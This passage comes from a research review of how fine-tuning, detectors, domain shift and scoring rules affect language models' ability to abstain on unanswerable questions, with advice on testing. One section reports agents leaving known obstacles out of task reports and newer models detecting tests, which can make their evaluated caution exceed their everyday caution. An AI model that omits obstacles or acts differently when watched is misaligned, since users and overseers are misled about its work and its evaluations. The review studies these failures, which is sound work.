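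They then asked questions that the models had no way of answering, and people judged whether each response acknowledged this. The table gives the range across the two models and three training sets.

| Training method | Appropriate abstention |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 0% in every case |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0–15% |
| Two methods designed to prevent forgetting | 0–27% |
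| R-Tuning | 0–19% |
| Experience replay, which mixes in other data | 49–81% |
| SEAT | 95–100% |

All the methods taught the new facts almost perfectly, so a developer who tested only those facts would see no problem. One test question was whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the event was too recent for Llama, which, before the training, said it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy," and after LoRA training, it named Ringo Starr.

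SEAT changes ordinary fine-tuning in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the model's weights, and it adds a penalty based on made-up names. For each training example, the researchers replace the person or thing it concerns with an invented one and require the model to respond as it did before training. The quantity to minimize is

L = L_new + γ · KL( p₀(y | x̃) ‖ p(y | x̃) )

Here L_new is the error on the new facts, and x̃ is a training example with its name replaced. p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to a response y, KL measures how far apart they are, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the model can learn a fact about one person without becoming equally confident about unfamiliar people.

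Both parts of SEAT help preserve abstention. In Llama trained on one of the invented sets, freezing weights alone preserved it on 81% of the questions, the penalty alone on 63%, and the two together on 95%. More sophisticated ways of choosing which weights to freeze raised the 81% to as much as 91%, but made no difference once the penalty was added. Models trained with SEAT still recalled 99.1% of ordinary facts correctly on average, so they weren't declining everything.

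Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to shifts in the models' hidden states. They prove that abstention can't fall far unless the hidden states for unknown questions move, but this doesn't show that the movement destroys recognition. A simpler explanation is that every training example rewards an answer, so the model learns that declining is never right. Reinforcement learning on answerable maths problems had a similar effect in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Instructing the fine-tuned models to abstain would help distinguish the two explanations, because it might restore abstention if they can still recognize unknown questions.

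Either way, the habit of answering spread from a narrow set of facts to unrelated questions, much as the habit of abstaining spread from the payphone problem. SEAT may prevent only part of this damage. Its penalty uses unfamiliar names, and the tests ask about things the model never learned, so it might not protect a model's ability to notice that a dose is missing or that a passage lacks the answer.

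#### Detectors wear out too

A detector that reads hidden states can also become less accurate when the model changes. Luo and colleagues derived an answerability direction from Qwen2.5 1.5B, then improved the model's reasoning with four methods and applied the same direction again. The training task was to pick the more plausible explanation for a pair of observations. In the "unanswerable" version, unrelated text replaces both observations.

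On that task, the direction's AUROC fell from 0.96 to between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the method. On HellaSwag, which none of the methods used for training, it fell from 0.92 to between 0.74 and 0.84. The team's own method had less effect in larger models, and at 7 billion parameters it lowered the HellaSwag AUROC by less than 0.02.

The team repaired much of the damage by training a small network, without answerability labels, to reconstruct the original hidden state from the altered one. For the four methods, this restored the AUROC to 0.94–0.97 on the training task and 0.87–0.89 on HellaSwag. These scores may overstate how well the direction detects missing information, because swapping in unrelated text leaves obvious traces. On SQuAD, where people wrote the unanswerable questions, the team's own method lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.78, and the repair raised it to 0.81.

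### Medicine

A model that abstains well on average can still fail to do so in a particular domain, such as medicine. In AbstentionBench, models abstained nearly perfectly on one set of questions with unknowable answers but hardly ever on MediQ's medical questions.

Training can help, as it did for Abstain-R1. Under the bell-curve assumption, the model's abstention rates on medical questions after training correspond to an AUROC of 0.82. Its AUROC across all eight domains is also 0.82, but individual domains range from about 0.64 for world knowledge to 0.99 for maths. A developer who had tested only maths would have greatly overestimated how well the model abstains on medical questions.

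The model still answered nearly half of the medical questions it should have declined. A lower threshold for declining would catch more of them, but at this level of discrimination, catching 80% would mean declining about a third of the answerable ones. The extra abstentions may also withhold good answers, as they did in the radiology experiment.

One model's results can't show whether models that abstain well in general also abstain well in medicine. In AgentAbstain, the correlation between models' abstention rates averaged 0.38 across pairs of categories, so rates in one category account for only about 14% of the variation in another. Those categories concern software tools, and noise lowers the correlation, but the result gives no reason to skip testing models on medical questions. AbstentionBench's public results cover many models on both medical and other questions, so researchers could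 calculate the same correlation for medicine.

### Agents that don't mention obstacles

An agent may find that a file it needs is missing, work around the problem, and report the task as finished. A question-answering test won't reveal this kind of failure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that, in two tests, the two new models left such obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as the older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

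*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The models had encountered these obstacles, so better detection of missing information wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. The reasoning models that wrote down a gap and then answered anyway behaved similarly, but the consequences of omitting an obstacle can be worse. A user can at least check an invented number, but may not know that a file was missing if the model reports the task as complete.

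Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. As with abstention, an instruction brought out behaviour the models were already capable of. The safer behaviour may therefore depend on the product, so a developer who uses the same model without those instructions can't rely on it.

A model that asks about missing information before a task won't necessarily report it honestly afterwards. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. That policy is sensible, because a wrong guess about a file's name matters less than one about which records to delete. But the newer models got worse at reporting gaps after the task.

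The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Partly for this reason, Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model is more cautious when it detects a test, its abstention rate will be higher in evaluations than in ordinary use.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Nature* (2026) that common evaluations reward guessing, which gives developers a reason to train models to answer even when unsure. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On such a test, a model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

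A penalty for wrong answers can change this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With t at 0.8, a wrong answer costs 4 points, so a model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

Penalizing wrong answers more heavily would remove one pressure towards guessing, but it would mainly change how confident a model must be before it answers. The penalty won't teach a model to recognize when a medical question is missing the patient's weight unless its training includes questions of that kind.

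### Resetting thresholds and mixing sources

Shifted scores cause much of the trouble, so an obvious remedy is to choose a new threshold for each subject, as Luo and colleagues did with their directions. On new datasets, the directions were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for asking Qwen2.5 7B whether each passage contained enough information. The team's two trained methods, which got no new threshold, did slightly worse than asking the model.

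The directions' advantage over asking comes almost entirely from MuSiQue:

| New dataset | Model's own verdict | Directions from the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6% | 83.7–85.2% |
| RepLiQA | 87.0% | 89.4–91.3% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 58.9% | 74.4–77.9% |
| MuSiQue, full | 53.5% | 68.7–70.4% |

On SQuAD, asking the model worked slightly better than using the directions. The comparison also favours the directions, because only their threshold was reset. The team could have reset the model's threshold too, by using the probability it gave to "not enough" instead of its yes-or-no answer. If MuSiQue mostly shifts the model's threshold, as Lavi and colleagues' results suggest, doing so might remove much of the gap.

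Another remedy is to train on several sources, so that a detector or model is less likely to learn the quirks of one. Luo and colleagues cut false abstention on HellaSwag from 26.9% to 9.9% by adding a second source. Raising the threshold for abstaining would also reduce false abstention, so the drop shows better discrimination only if correct abstention did not fall too.

Training on several datasets doesn't always produce a threshold that works on new data. Kamiński and colleagues' safeguard was trained on more than one dataset and still flagged almost every maths problem, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, trained on three, worked on two new datasets without adjustment. The difference may be that Nguyen and colleagues' new questions were unanswerable for the same reasons as their training questions, while the safeguard was tested on a reason missing from its training data. If so,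 the training data must cover every reason that will come up in use, as well as a range of subjects.

### What to test in a new subject

A developer who has trained a model to abstain on maths may want to use it to answer pet owners' questions about medicines. The developer first needs test questions about pet medicines that cover each reason to abstain separately. One question might leave out the dog's weight, another might include a leaflet that gives no dose for cats, and a third might concern a drug that doesn't exist. Others should concern matters that no study has settled, or a product withdrawn after the model's training ended.

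The questions should come in minimal pairs, so that the model can't succeed by reacting to style. Some gaps should leave no trace in the text, because a phrase such as "that dose" with no dose before it reveals that something is missing. The developer should report correct and false abstention for each ground, along with AUROC if the system produces a score. A single average could hide a complete failure on one ground, as it would have for SQuAD in the safeguard experiment.

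More test questions make these estimates more precise. If the model declines none of 300 answerable questions, the developer can be 95% confident that its false abstention rate is below about 1%. If it correctly abstains on 80 of 100 questions that are unanswerable for the same reason, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

The test also has to reflect how often real questions are unanswerable. Llama's SQuAD direction flagged 80% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, 84% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are unanswerable, 22% of its flags are correct, and most people whose questions are refused had asked something answerable. The threshold for flagging should depend on this share and on the relative harm of missing an unanswerable question and refusing an answerable one, which may differ between a question about vitamins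 and one about insulin.

Any trained method or detector should have to do better on these questions than a one-line instruction to abstain, and better than abstaining every time. The developer should also check whether the model identifies the right gap, since an owner who learns that the weight is missing can supply it. If the product holds conversations, the test needs to include gaps that the user fills over several messages. If it acts as an agent, the developer can deliberately remove a file or record and compare the agent's final report with the log.

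Abstention test results apply only to the version of the model tested. After fine-tuning on a new price list, the model may recite every price correctly but no longer ask what the dog weighs, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after each update. Checking a sample of real conversations also helps, particularly for models that behave differently when they recognize a test.
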